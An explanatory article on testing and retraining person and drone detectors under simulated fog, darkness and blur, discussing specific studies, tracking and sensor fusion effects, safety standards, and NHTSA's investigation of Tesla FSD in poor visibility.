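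Both tests give a miss rate of 40%. If the misses were unrelated, we would expect only 16 mannequins to be missed in both, so an overlap of 32 would be good evidence that misses in the simulation predict misses in real fog. Some of that overlap would come from distance, because faraway mannequins disappear in any fog, so the tester should also compare mannequins at the same distance to see whether the simulation predicts which clothes and poses cause misses.

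The chamber's length limits the test to fairly thick fog. At 30 m, an object keeps 55% of its contrast in fog with a visibility of 150 m and 17% in fog with a visibility of 50 m.

Comparing miss rates between groups of people is an easier check. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on real day and night images and found higher average miss rates at night for every demographic group. From day to night, the gap between people with dark and light skin grew from 0.15 to 3.16 percentage points, and the gap between children and adults grew from 22.45 to 25.48 points. A tester could darken the daytime images and check whether the gaps widen by similar amounts. If the skin-tone gap stayed at 0.15 points, the simulation would probably be missing something that makes dark-skinned pedestrians harder to detect at night. However, the people photographed by day and by night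 could also differ in clothing, distance or surroundings.

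## Does retraining on the failures fix them?

If a test shows that a detector misses people in dim light, retraining it on dim images usually raises its score in simulated darkness. Retraining is much less certain to help it find more people at dusk, and it may find fewer in conditions it used to handle well.

Developers usually retrain in a loop:

1. Group the failures by what the missed people have in common, such as small size or a hedge behind them. The failures can come from a labelled test or from comparing clean and blurred runs of unlabelled video.
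2. Look for the cause, and check it by changing only that feature in the same images.
3. Add training images that contain the cause, either new photographs or degraded copies of old ones.
4. Retrain with the same settings as before, so that a change in the result comes from the new images.
5. Test again on clean images, on degradations kept out of training and on real images of the condition. Then go back to step 1, because the retrained detector will have different failures.

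### Real photographs or degraded copies?

Degraded copies of images are easy to make because the original labels still apply and a developer can generate thousands of copies overnight, at any strength of degradation. They are a sensible place to start when retraining a model to fix failures caused by blur or darkness.

Retraining on degraded copies of the training photographs doesn't help when something is missing from those photographs altogether. Blurring the existing photographs would not have added any yellow clothing for the early perception system that had trouble with people in yellow. The developer would have needed new pictures, or at least software that recolours clothes.

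Finding new pictures of rare things takes a lot of work. If one pedestrian in 500 wears a high-visibility vest, annotators would have to go through a million pedestrians in ordinary footage to collect 2,000 examples. Sending a photographer to construction sites is much quicker. She should also photograph people in yellow elsewhere, or the detector may learn to detect them only when there are traffic cones nearby.

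Very strong degradation can make a training image harmful. If a copy is so dark that no trace of a person remains, the label still trains the network to report someone there. The network can only do that by memorising the photograph or guessing from the surroundings, and guessing will produce false positives on other images. A developer can avoid this by leaving out copies in which human viewers can't find the person.

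### Keeping the test out of the training

Suppose a developer adds simulated fog to her training images, retrains, and finds that recall in the same simulated fog has doubled. She now knows that the training worked, but the detector may have learned the habits of her fog software instead of learning to see through fog. Each further test rules out a different disappointment:

| Test after retraining | What a good result shows |
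|---|---|
| Same degradation, same strength | The detector learned from the new images |
| Same degradation, unseen strength | It didn't only learn particular strengths |
| Unseen types of degradation | It became more robust in general, or at least no worse |
| Clean images | It still works in good conditions |
| Real fog or darkness | The simulation was close enough to be useful |

This is why Michaelis and colleagues ask developers not to train on any of the 15 degradations in their benchmark, which is meant to measure robustness to "previously unseen corruptions". Developers can use the four extra types, such as Gaussian blur, to compare versions during development. A detector trained on the 15 could still get a high score, but its score wouldn't measure the same thing as other detectors' scores.

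A degradation left out of training can still closely resemble one that was included. Gaussian blur and defocus blur, for example, both average neighbouring pixels, so training a detector on one prepares it well for the other. To find out whether a detector can handle unfamiliar damage, a tester should keep a whole family of degradations, such as every kind of blur, out of training.

The photographs used to find failures also have to be separate from the test photographs. If the developer looks for failures in the test set and then trains on copies of those photographs, the detector has already seen the test scenes. Pavlitskaya avoided this by setting aside a third of the training photographs for finding failures.

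Retesting only on the list of known failures overstates how much retraining helped. Training the same detector again with a different random seed would recover some of the people on the list by luck and start missing about as many who aren't on it. If luck alone recovers 15 of 100 listed people, a retrained detector that recovers 20 has barely improved. Testing on a fresh random sample of people avoids this bias.

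Even a separate test will tend to overstate recall if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose she retrains ten times, every version has a true recall of 60%, and chance independently moves each measured result by about 2 percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 63% on average. She should choose the version on one set of images and measure its recall on another set she has not used before.

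### Retraining a crowd detector on its own failures

In a 2022 experiment, Pavlitskaya tested YOLOv3 on person detection, retrained it on its failures, and tested it again. YOLOv3 is now old, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

Pavlitskaya trained the detector on about 10,000 photographs of crowds and used another 5,000 to look for failures. Software altered each sampled photograph by changing its brightness, contrast, colour or sharpness, mirroring it, shifting it by up to two pixels and rescaling it. It discarded results that no longer resembled the original. An altered photograph $x'$ counted as a bug if

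$$\frac{\text{mAP}(x')}{\text{mAP}(x)}\le\alpha$$

where $x$ is the original and $\alpha$ is 0.6 or 0.3. With 0.6, for example, the detector had to lose at least 40% of its score on that photograph. After three rounds of 1,000 photographs, the software altered the bugs again in five more rounds, on the theory that an image that had already caused one failure might easily cause another. Some versions of the detector instead learned from adversarial images, which an attack had altered to make the detector flood the picture with false boxes.

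The paper gives the gains as percentages of the original scores. (One sentence calls them percentage points, which would make them look far larger.) Converted back into scores, the averages are:

| Test images | Before retraining | After, ordinary bugs | After, adversarial bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| 15 degradations, five levels | 25.3 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial | 28.7 | 46.2 | 47.2 |

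The improvements are large, but the last two columns are suspiciously similar. Retraining on adversarial images helped with blur, noise and fog almost as much as retraining on ordinary altered images did, and both raised the clean score by about 11 points. If the detector had mainly learned from the particular failures, the two kinds of training should have helped on different kinds of images.

Extra photographs are a likely explanation for the improvement. Whenever the software found a bug, it added both the altered photograph and its original to the training set. These originals came from the 5,000 photographs that the first detector had not been trained on, and more crowd photographs would probably improve any crowd detector. To settle this, the experiment would have needed a detector retrained on the same originals without their altered copies.

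After retraining on ordinary bugs, the detector was somewhat more robust relative to its clean score, keeping about 63% of that score on degraded images, up from 58%. But the test wasn't entirely new to it, because the alterations had included lower contrast and reduced sharpness, which resemble some of the 15 degradations.

The experiment was really about neuron coverage, an idea borrowed from software testing. Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because a bug can hide in any part that no test reaches. For a neural network, the simplest equivalent is the share of its neurons that respond to an image above some threshold:

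$$\text{NC}(x)=\frac{\text{number of neurons activated by }x}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

Altered images with higher coverage might expose new kinds of failure and make better training material. To test this, Pavlitskaya trained some versions of the model on all bugs and others only on bugs that also raised coverage, using three definitions of coverage. With ordinary alterations, the score on degraded images rose by 37% on average with the coverage requirement and 39% without it. Pavlitskaya concludes that coverage gave no benefit, and the paper's other comparisons support this.

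The evidence is weaker for a second conclusion, that training on many mild failures works better than training on fewer severe ones. For the versions trained on ordinary bugs, the looser limit of 0.6 gave a higher score on degraded images in only three of five comparisons.

### Training for the dark

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested whether training on moderate darkness would help in deeper darkness. Their three detectors had found nobody in the lower-altitude drone footage at the strongest level of simulated low light. They retrained each detector on the original photographs plus a copy of each photograph darkened to one of the two milder levels, leaving the strongest level out of training.

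| Detector | Recall at the unseen level, before and after | Mean change in recall, 24 other conditions | Conditions that lost more than 0.03 | Confidence threshold, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0 → 0.121 | +0.037 | 0 | 0.96 → 0.65 |
| RT-DETR | 0 → 0.059 | −0.043 | 17 | 0.60 → 0.55 |
| YOLOv11 | 0 → 0.188 | −0.019 | 8 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

The retrained YOLOv11 finds about 206 of the 1,097 people, Faster R-CNN about 133 and RT-DETR about 65. So the dark images contained usable information, and the detectors' failure was partly due to their training. But even YOLOv11 still misses about four out of five people, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani rightly call a failed search.

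A lower threshold would recover more people but add an unknown number of false alarms. YOLOv11's mAP₅₀ at the unseen level rose to 0.368, so it could find at least 37% of the people at that level.

The 24 other conditions are the remaining eight degradations at three levels each. In these conditions, retraining on the same images helped one detector and hurt two. RT-DETR lost up to 0.116 in a single condition and 0.030 on clean images. The loss on clean images is about 33 people, compared with the 65 RT-DETR gained in the deepest darkness, so a team that flies mostly by day would lose more than it gained by retraining this detector.

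Faster R-CNN's improvement may be partly or entirely due to a lower threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose a new threshold for each retrained detector, using clean images as before, and Faster R-CNN's fell from 0.96 to 0.65. The drop may only reflect a change in how the retrained model scores its boxes. But it could also have let through more boxes in every condition, which would raise recall in smoke or rain even if the detector had learned nothing about either. The mean change covers only recall, so it doesn't count any additional false positives. YOLOv11's threshold stayed at 0.30, which makes its results easier to interpret. The paper also doesn't report results for a detector retrained for the same time on clean images only, so some of the changes could come from the extra training.

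On the 300 real night photographs, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people, up from 2. The two extra people could easily be luck, and the gain is too small for a search team to notice. Training on darkened images could still help at night, because the change from open country to city streets may have caused most of the misses. If so, the detector needs street photographs more than dark ones.

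### Training for fog, and the cost in clear weather

Two studies from 2026 examine whether a detector trained on foggy images gets worse on clear ones. The targets in both are small drones in the sky, not people. A drone usually has a plain background, while a person may stand in front of hedges and parked cars, so the gains and losses could be much larger or smaller for people.

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained one YOLOv5m detector on clear images and another on an even mix of clear and foggy ones. They then tested both at ten strengths of simulated fog. These are some of the scores (mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and over three training runs):

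| Fog setting | Trained on clear images | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The retrained detector does much better in moderate fog, but both detectors fail in the thickest fog. Retraining lowers the score in clear weather by 0.052, or 9%, mostly because the boxes fit less tightly. If an IoU of 0.5 is enough for a box to count as correct, the score falls by only 2%, from 0.956 to 0.938.

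That still leaves some extra errors in clear weather. The share of drones missed rises from 8.1% to 10.4%, and the share of boxes with no drone in them rises from 2.9% to 5.4%. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute the decline more to false alarms than to misses, but both increased in these figures. They also cite an earlier study of a detector that combines lidar with a camera, in which similar training lowered performance in clear conditions by 8.2%.

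Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often there is fog. If all ten strengths are equally common, fog training raises the score by 0.22 on average in fog and lowers it by 0.052 in clear weather. The fog-trained detector then has the higher average score if more than a share $q$ of images are foggy:

$$0.22\,q=0.052\,(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.19$$

At an airport with fog on 5% of days, the clear-trained detector would do better on average. A developer might still prefer the other detector, because the clear-trained one misses nearly everyone on foggy days. She could also install both and switch between them, if the system can recognise fog reliably.

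Retraining probably helps less in fog than the measured gains suggest. The researchers trained on the same ten fog strengths that they tested. Their fog also ignores distance. It is always thickest in the middle of the frame, where most of the drones are, because the camera operators kept them centred. A detector could learn this fixed pattern and lose the benefit in any other fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues tested evenly spread fog, but only on the detector trained on clear images.

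Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, trained three sizes of YOLO11 with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the images replaced by foggy versions, using estimated distances to generate the fog. Because they replaced images instead of adding them, every detector saw the same number of photographs. The improvement therefore can't be due to extra training images, which may have contributed to Pavlitskaya's result. Most of the improvement came from going from no foggy images to some, and the exact proportion mattered less.

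They also tried removing the fog from the test images with a restoration network. This helped detectors trained only on clear images, but didn't return them to their clear-weather scores. For fog-trained detectors, restoration helped little and sometimes made results slightly worse, perhaps because it altered the few pixels that made up the drone.

Half-fog training did not consistently lower scores in clear weather when Pouladi and colleagues used the detectors to track drones through video. They tested three detectors on four clear videos. With one of the two tracking programs, the half-fog version scored higher than the clear-trained one in eight of the twelve comparisons, the same in three and lower by 0.005 in one.

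This doesn't contradict the 9% loss in the other study, because the tests differ. The tracking score counts misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups, but isn't affected by slightly loose boxes. The videos also came from a different dataset than the training images, and more varied training may have helped the detectors adapt to it. Four videos are too few to show that fog training does no harm, and the foggy tests again used the same fog strengths as the training.

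### Why gains transfer to some degradations and not others

Imagine a detector that adds up evidence from a person's fine edges, outline and colour, and reports a person if the total reaches 0.5. At first it relies mostly on fine edges, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Out-of-focus training images teach it that edges are unreliable, and the weights shift to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The middle columns show how much of each cue survives:

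| Image | Edges | Outline | Colour | Total before retraining | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Out of focus | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Motion blur | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Orange firelight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The detector now also works better on images with motion blur, though it wasn't trained on any, because motion blur destroys the same cue as being out of focus. But it has started to miss people in firelight, where the colour it now relies on is gone. Its result on clean images hasn't changed, so a developer who tested only clean and out-of-focus images would think the retraining had fully succeeded.

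Real networks use thousands of unnamed features, so it is hard to predict which degradations count as similar for a given detector. Two detectors can start from different features, which may be why the same darkened photographs helped Faster R-CNN elsewhere and hurt RT-DETR.

Transfer can be narrower than this example suggests. Michaelis and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which training an image classifier on one type of degradation didn't improve its results on others, and training on several types still left it poor at new ones. But they also cite a 2019 study in which developers looked for rainy images that made an object detector fail, added simulated rain to its training set, and reported better results in real rain.

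A more general approach is to vary the training images in ways that don't imitate any test degradation. Michaelis and colleagues used artwork-style copies, which scramble textures and colours but keep most outlines, so a network trained on them is more likely to rely on shape. They report that this substantially improved robustness to all kinds of degradation, though training on the copies alone badly lowered the score on clean images.

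Training on general variation can also make a model less accurate. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise traffic signs in tiny images. One version used AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each picture. In the heaviest rain, it was right 29.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a version trained on clean images alone. The comparison is a little unfair to AugMix, because the researchers left out the part of the original method that encourages a network to give the same answer for every altered copy.

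The same experiments show that the best training strength isn't always the strength of the test. Other versions learned from signs with rain and snow added by a generative network, at either level 2 or level 5. For the heaviest snow, training at level 5 was better by 2 or 3 points. For the heaviest rain, the best version trained at level 2 was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best one trained at level 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the right strength depends on the type of damage. The strongest artificial rain may have left too little of a sign visible to learn much from. The signs filled the frame, so these results are only a hint for person detectors, but trying two or three training strengths takes little effort.

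### When more training doesn't cure a known failure

Koopman warns that even when developers know what went wrong, training on it "might not work". He cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a US school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

He says the reason isn't yet clear, but speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause. In an end-to-end system, a single network learns to turn camera images and other sensor data into driving decisions. This lets developers build sophisticated behaviour with less initial engineering, but if the network learns to do something wrong, it may be very hard to work out which new training examples would correct it.

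One case is weak evidence for a general rule, and this one concerns the behavior of a whole car. A robotaxi can detect a school bus perfectly and still fail to stop for it. A separate person detector is easier to check because its developers can count the people it misses before and after retraining. But the experiments with darkness and fog give the warning some support. The developers in those experiments also knew the cause of the failures and trained on it directly, but their detectors still missed most of their targets in the worst conditions.

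Koopman also objects that there are too many rare situations for developers to train on them all. He argues that developers should aim to fix enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that for each one they should change how the company operates its vehicles as well as retrain the model. For a drone team, that could mean flying a thermal camera at night until the retrained detector has passed a test on real night images.

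## What does a test result say about a whole vehicle or drone?

A car may still avoid a pedestrian its detector misses in one blurred image. Its camera takes many pictures a second, a radar may pick up the same person, and the car may have plenty of room to stop. A drone usually films each patch of ground in several frames, so it has more than one chance to detect someone. To estimate the rate of accidents or failed searches from a miss rate on single images, we need to know how often the rest of the system fails when the detector does.

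### Ten frames in a row

Most systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, a program that links boxes around the same object across successive frames. The tracker predicts where a person should appear next and keeps tracking them for a few frames without a new box, so short gaps in detection do little harm.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses her in ten frames in a row is $0.3^{10}$, or about one in 170,000. But fog that hides her in one frame is still there in the next. If $w_c$ is again the share of pedestrians in condition $c$, and $m_c$ is now the miss rate per frame, the chance of missing someone in all $n$ frames is

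$$P=\sum_c w_c\,m_c^{\,n}$$

This still treats misses as independent within each condition. The result depends heavily on how the 30% is made up:

| Where the misses happen | Average miss rate per frame | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 30% everywhere | 30% | 0.0006% |
| 10% in clear air (three-quarters of pedestrians), 90% in fog (one-quarter) | 30% | 9% |
| 0% in clear air (70% of pedestrians), 100% in fog (30%) | 30% | 30% |

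A test on single images would give all three detectors the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to run them on video and record how long each person goes undetected.

Simulated degradation can hide this problem. If the software draws a new fog pattern or blur direction for every frame, some frames will happen to be easier for the detector, and tracking will seem to work better than it would in real fog. Sensor noise does change from frame to frame, but fog should stay consistent.

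Tracking can also make a weak detector worse. To keep the vehicle from braking for a shadow, a tracker may ignore an object until the detector has found it in, say, three of the last five frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames, and the misses are independent, the tracker confirms her within a given five frames 84% of the time. At a miss rate of 90%, it confirms her less than 1% of the time, although the detector still finds her in one frame out of ten.

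### Room to stop

At 30 miles per hour, a car with a camera that takes 30 frames a second moves about 0.45 m per frame. Vassilev and colleagues' stopping distance at that speed is 26 m on a dry road, including a one-second reaction time. The number of frames in which the detector can find someone in time is therefore quite limited:

| Distance at which the person first becomes detectable | Frames before the car must react |
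|---|---|
| 60 m | 76 |
| 40 m | 31 |
| 30 m | 9 |
| 25 m | 0 |

Fog raises the miss rate in each frame and leaves fewer frames in which to detect a person. If a man steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead, even a perfect detector can't prevent the collision at this speed unless the system reacts in much less than one second or steers around him.

A late detection is still better than none because the car can slow down before impact. About half of the 26 m is reaction distance, which leaves roughly 13 m for braking. If the car starts braking 6.5 m before the pedestrian, it hits her at about $30\sqrt{0.5}$, or 21 miles per hour, instead of 30. A full assessment should therefore record the speed of each impact as well as the number of people hit.

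### When a second sensor helps

Suppose the camera misses 30% of pedestrians and a radar misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated and either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses 3%. If the radar mainly misses people whom the camera also misses, the car could miss as many as 10%.

The benefit disappears if the car brakes only when both sensors agree. It then responds to $0.7\times0.9$, or 63%, of pedestrians and misses 37%, more than the camera alone would miss. Designers still have a reason to require agreement, because braking for nothing is also dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes truckers' complaints about brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass, and an investigation into trucks that sometimes stopped completely in their lane with nothing ahead.

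A developer can't tell from the camera's miss rate alone whether a car is safer or more dangerous than its detector. They also have to know how the car combines its sensors and how often those sensors miss the same people.

### Testing a component and a driving system

A test on stored images is an offline test, because the images stay the same whatever the model does. In an online test, the model drives a car, usually in a simulator, and every steering error changes what the camera sees next. Small errors can add up until the car leaves the road, though the car may also recover from large ones.

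Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, ran both kinds of test. They searched 2,943 papers, selected 20 relevant ones and collected 38 types of image change from them, including noise, blur, weather, distortion and altered colours. They dropped five types because the altered images were no longer valid driving images. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, and a simulator running at 30 frames a second allows only 33.3. For the remaining 32, they increased the strength until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum at the level just before that, and divided the range into five steps.

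The study did not test person detection. Its offline test used SegFormer, a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or vehicle. Its online test used DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, at all five strengths, which makes 50 runs per change and simulator. These are some of the averages:

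| Change | SegFormer's score (IoU) | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise was among the corruptions that hurt SegFormer most, but it barely affected the driving. Snow hardly changed SegFormer's score, yet the car failed to finish most of its snow runs in Udacity. But DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's output, so the table compares two networks with different jobs and can't show how often a perception error leads to a driving error within one system. Measuring that would require running the same detector both on stored images and inside the car.

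Results also differed between the two simulators, even though both used the same network design. Snow was far more harmful in Udacity, while contrast was far more harmful in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the cars' different physics may explain why failures were more common in Udacity, and they recommend testing in more than one simulator. They trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so differences in training may also have contributed.

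A run can fail without a crash. With increased colour saturation in Donkey Car, DAVE-2 failed 27 of 50 runs, every time because it took more than 200 seconds. Driving can also get worse in runs that are completed. With Gaussian noise in Udacity, 86% of runs were still successful, but a measure of sideways wobble rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

The researchers then trained both networks on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. For SegFormer, they added copies of images, altered at maximum strength, to the training data. For DAVE-2, they used continuous learning. While the network drove using altered images, a conventional controller that had the route recorded the actions it would have taken, and the network then learned from those recordings.

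| Simulated weather | SegFormer, before and after | Roads completed by DAVE-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 → 0.718 | 64% → 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 → 0.520 | 14% → 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 → 0.650 | 42% → 78% |

The paper reports its largest gain for the darkest setting, from 5% to 85% of roads. The 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the same table lists only seven failures on about 15 roads.

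It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the altered images. The extra training used scenes and roads new to the original networks, and both networks improved in clear weather too. As in Pavlitskaya's crowd experiment, a version trained on the same new scenes without alterations would have shown this. DAVE-2's wobble on clear roads rose from 2.3% to 5.2%, which may partly be because the measure covers only completed runs and DAVE-2 now completed harder roads.

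### What standards require

None of the main standards for this kind of system sets a pass mark for degraded images.

ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. A typical case is a working camera that can't see into a low sun. Developers have to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, estimate the risk, improve the design or restrict its use, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set the acceptance criteria themselves and have to justify them.

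ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It describes how to turn a safety requirement for the car into requirements for a trained model and its data, and how to assemble evidence that those requirements are met. A perturbation test can be part of that evidence, but the developer chooses the acceptable miss rate.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about neural networks in general. Part 1 surveys ways to assess robustness. Part 2 covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a defined range, whereas a perturbation test checks only the images that the tester generates. Both parts let the user decide how robust a network has to be.

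Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make it as resilient as possible to errors and problems in its surroundings. The article gives no figure for recall in fog. It also doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval laws, but the Act requires the EU to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

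A universal pass mark would be hard to justify, because the same miss rate can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another. A delivery robot at walking pace has many more frames in which to detect a person than a car on a main road does. But if developers choose their own limits, anyone who sees only the claim of compliance may struggle to tell a lenient limit from a strict one. Buyers and regulators therefore need to know the limit and the reasons for it.

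### Braking tests with a real car

The US has a pass mark for pedestrian emergency braking, but it applies to the whole car. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA expects it to save at least 360 lives a year.

According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 miles per hour. In the tests, the car approaches a dummy and must avoid touching it. The night tests use a nearly dark track, with the headlights on low or high beam. In another scenario, the dummy crosses from behind an obstruction, which leaves the tracker very few frames. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*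 (2024) corrected an error in that scenario.

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told Carrier Management (2024) that IIHS had specifically asked for tests in the dark because its research had found that existing systems performed poorly in those conditions. The problem evidently persists, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that systems in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models had trouble in low light and at high speed.

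Partly for that reason, NHTSA proposed on November 24, 2026, to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although some trade publications reported the delay as settled. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal also includes procedures for checking that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

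The carmakers' association sued over the standard in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the association objects mainly to the requirement to avoid other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour. It also predicts that cars built to the standard will brake erratically. This concern is reasonable because a system that reacts to weaker evidence usually produces more false alarms.

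A track test includes the headlights, tracking, other sensors, software delays and brakes that a perturbation test leaves out. It also removes any doubt about whether simulated darkness resembles real darkness. But each run takes time and a car, so testers can't do many. If a car avoids a pedestrian dummy in all 20 night runs, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in that scenario is below about 14%.

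Track tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. FMVSS 127's procedure excludes fog and rain, so a car that passes at night may still fail in fog or rain. Clothing can matter too, as IIHS found when it put reflective strips on its dummy. A perturbation test can run overnight on images of thousands of differently dressed people in simulated fog, and the people the model misses can help a developer choose which few cases to try on the track.

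### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating what happens when poor visibility impairs a driver assistance system without the driver knowing. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras and needs a driver to supervise it. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, the first investigation began in October 2024, after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to assess how well the system detects reduced visibility and responds to it.

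On March 18, 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a step it has to take before it can seek a recall. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of cars under investigation at about 3.2 million. It describes the problem as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* lists nine incidents that may be related, including one fatal crash and two with injuries. It also lists six more crashes under examination.

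Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The agency also found other crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the warning system after a pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

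A warning has to come early to be useful. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, a car at 60 miles per hour travels 80 m in that time. Fog also hides the obstacle from both the driver and the camera, so we can't treat the driver as a second sensor whose misses are independent of the camera's.

The crashes show that this kind of failure can happen on real roads, but not how common it is, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. There may also be more than nine crashes, since NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The agency hasn't concluded that the system is defective. It asked Tesla for more details on July 2, 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). After a crash that October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*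 described the analysis as still under way.

### What a safety argument needs

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a car that relies partly on a person detector, it has to support several claims, and a perturbation test helps with only some of them:

| Claim | What a perturbation test adds | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| We know which conditions the car will meet | Nothing | Weather and traffic records from the places where it will drive |
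| The detector finds people in those conditions | Miss rates in simulated versions | Real images with people at known distances |
| Misses don't last long | Little, if it uses single photographs | Video, with the length of every gap |
| Other sensors find the people the camera misses | Nothing | Recordings from all sensors in the same weather |
| The car stops in time | Nothing | Driving simulations and track tests |
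| The car recognises poor visibility and slows down | Images that should trigger the response | Track tests, and the rate of false warnings on real roads |

The developer also has to combine these results without assuming that failures are independent. The developer can calculate an average by weighting each condition by how often people meet it, but must use the chance of a dangerous gap in detection rather than the miss rate per frame.

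A bad result in a perturbation test is often more useful than a good one. If a detector finds nobody in simulated dusk, a drone team can stop relying on it at dusk until a test on real images shows that it works. The simulation may have been too harsh, but in that case the team has only had to run another test. A good result supports only the second claim in the table, and only as far as the simulated images resemble real ones.

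Companies also have to keep collecting evidence after the system enters service. A software update can change which people the detector misses, and the car may encounter weather the tests didn't include. Near-misses are particularly useful evidence because they are more common than crashes. But as the Tesla case suggests, a company can learn from its records only if it can reliably find the relevant events in them.

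### What a buyer can ask for

An emergency agency that buys a drone system can't usually build a full safety argument itself, but it can insist on better test results. Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose that every report on a search-and-rescue detector include at least five things:

1. recall in each named condition, such as night, smoke or rain, at the one confidence threshold that the team will use in flight
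2. a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as mAP
3. the image size and the typical size of a person in pixels, for any result on blur or rain
4. precision as well as recall in each condition
5. for any attempted fix, its effect on all the other conditions and on real images

Their software produces the first four items for any detector a user connects to it, and they suggest that agencies make the list a condition of purchase. This seems a sensible minimum, because it would prevent a vendor from advertising only a clear-weather score, or a fix that works only in simulated darkness.

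Besides the five items on the list, a buyer should ask how many people and separate scenes are behind each figure. The buyer should also ask how long people go undetected in video, because all five items can come from single photographs, and what the operator sees when conditions are too poor for the detector.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani advise agencies to use something else as the main search method in any condition where the detector's recall is close to zero, and to tell operators beforehand which conditions those are. They don't advise giving up these systems, which help in daylight and often cover ground that nobody would otherwise search.
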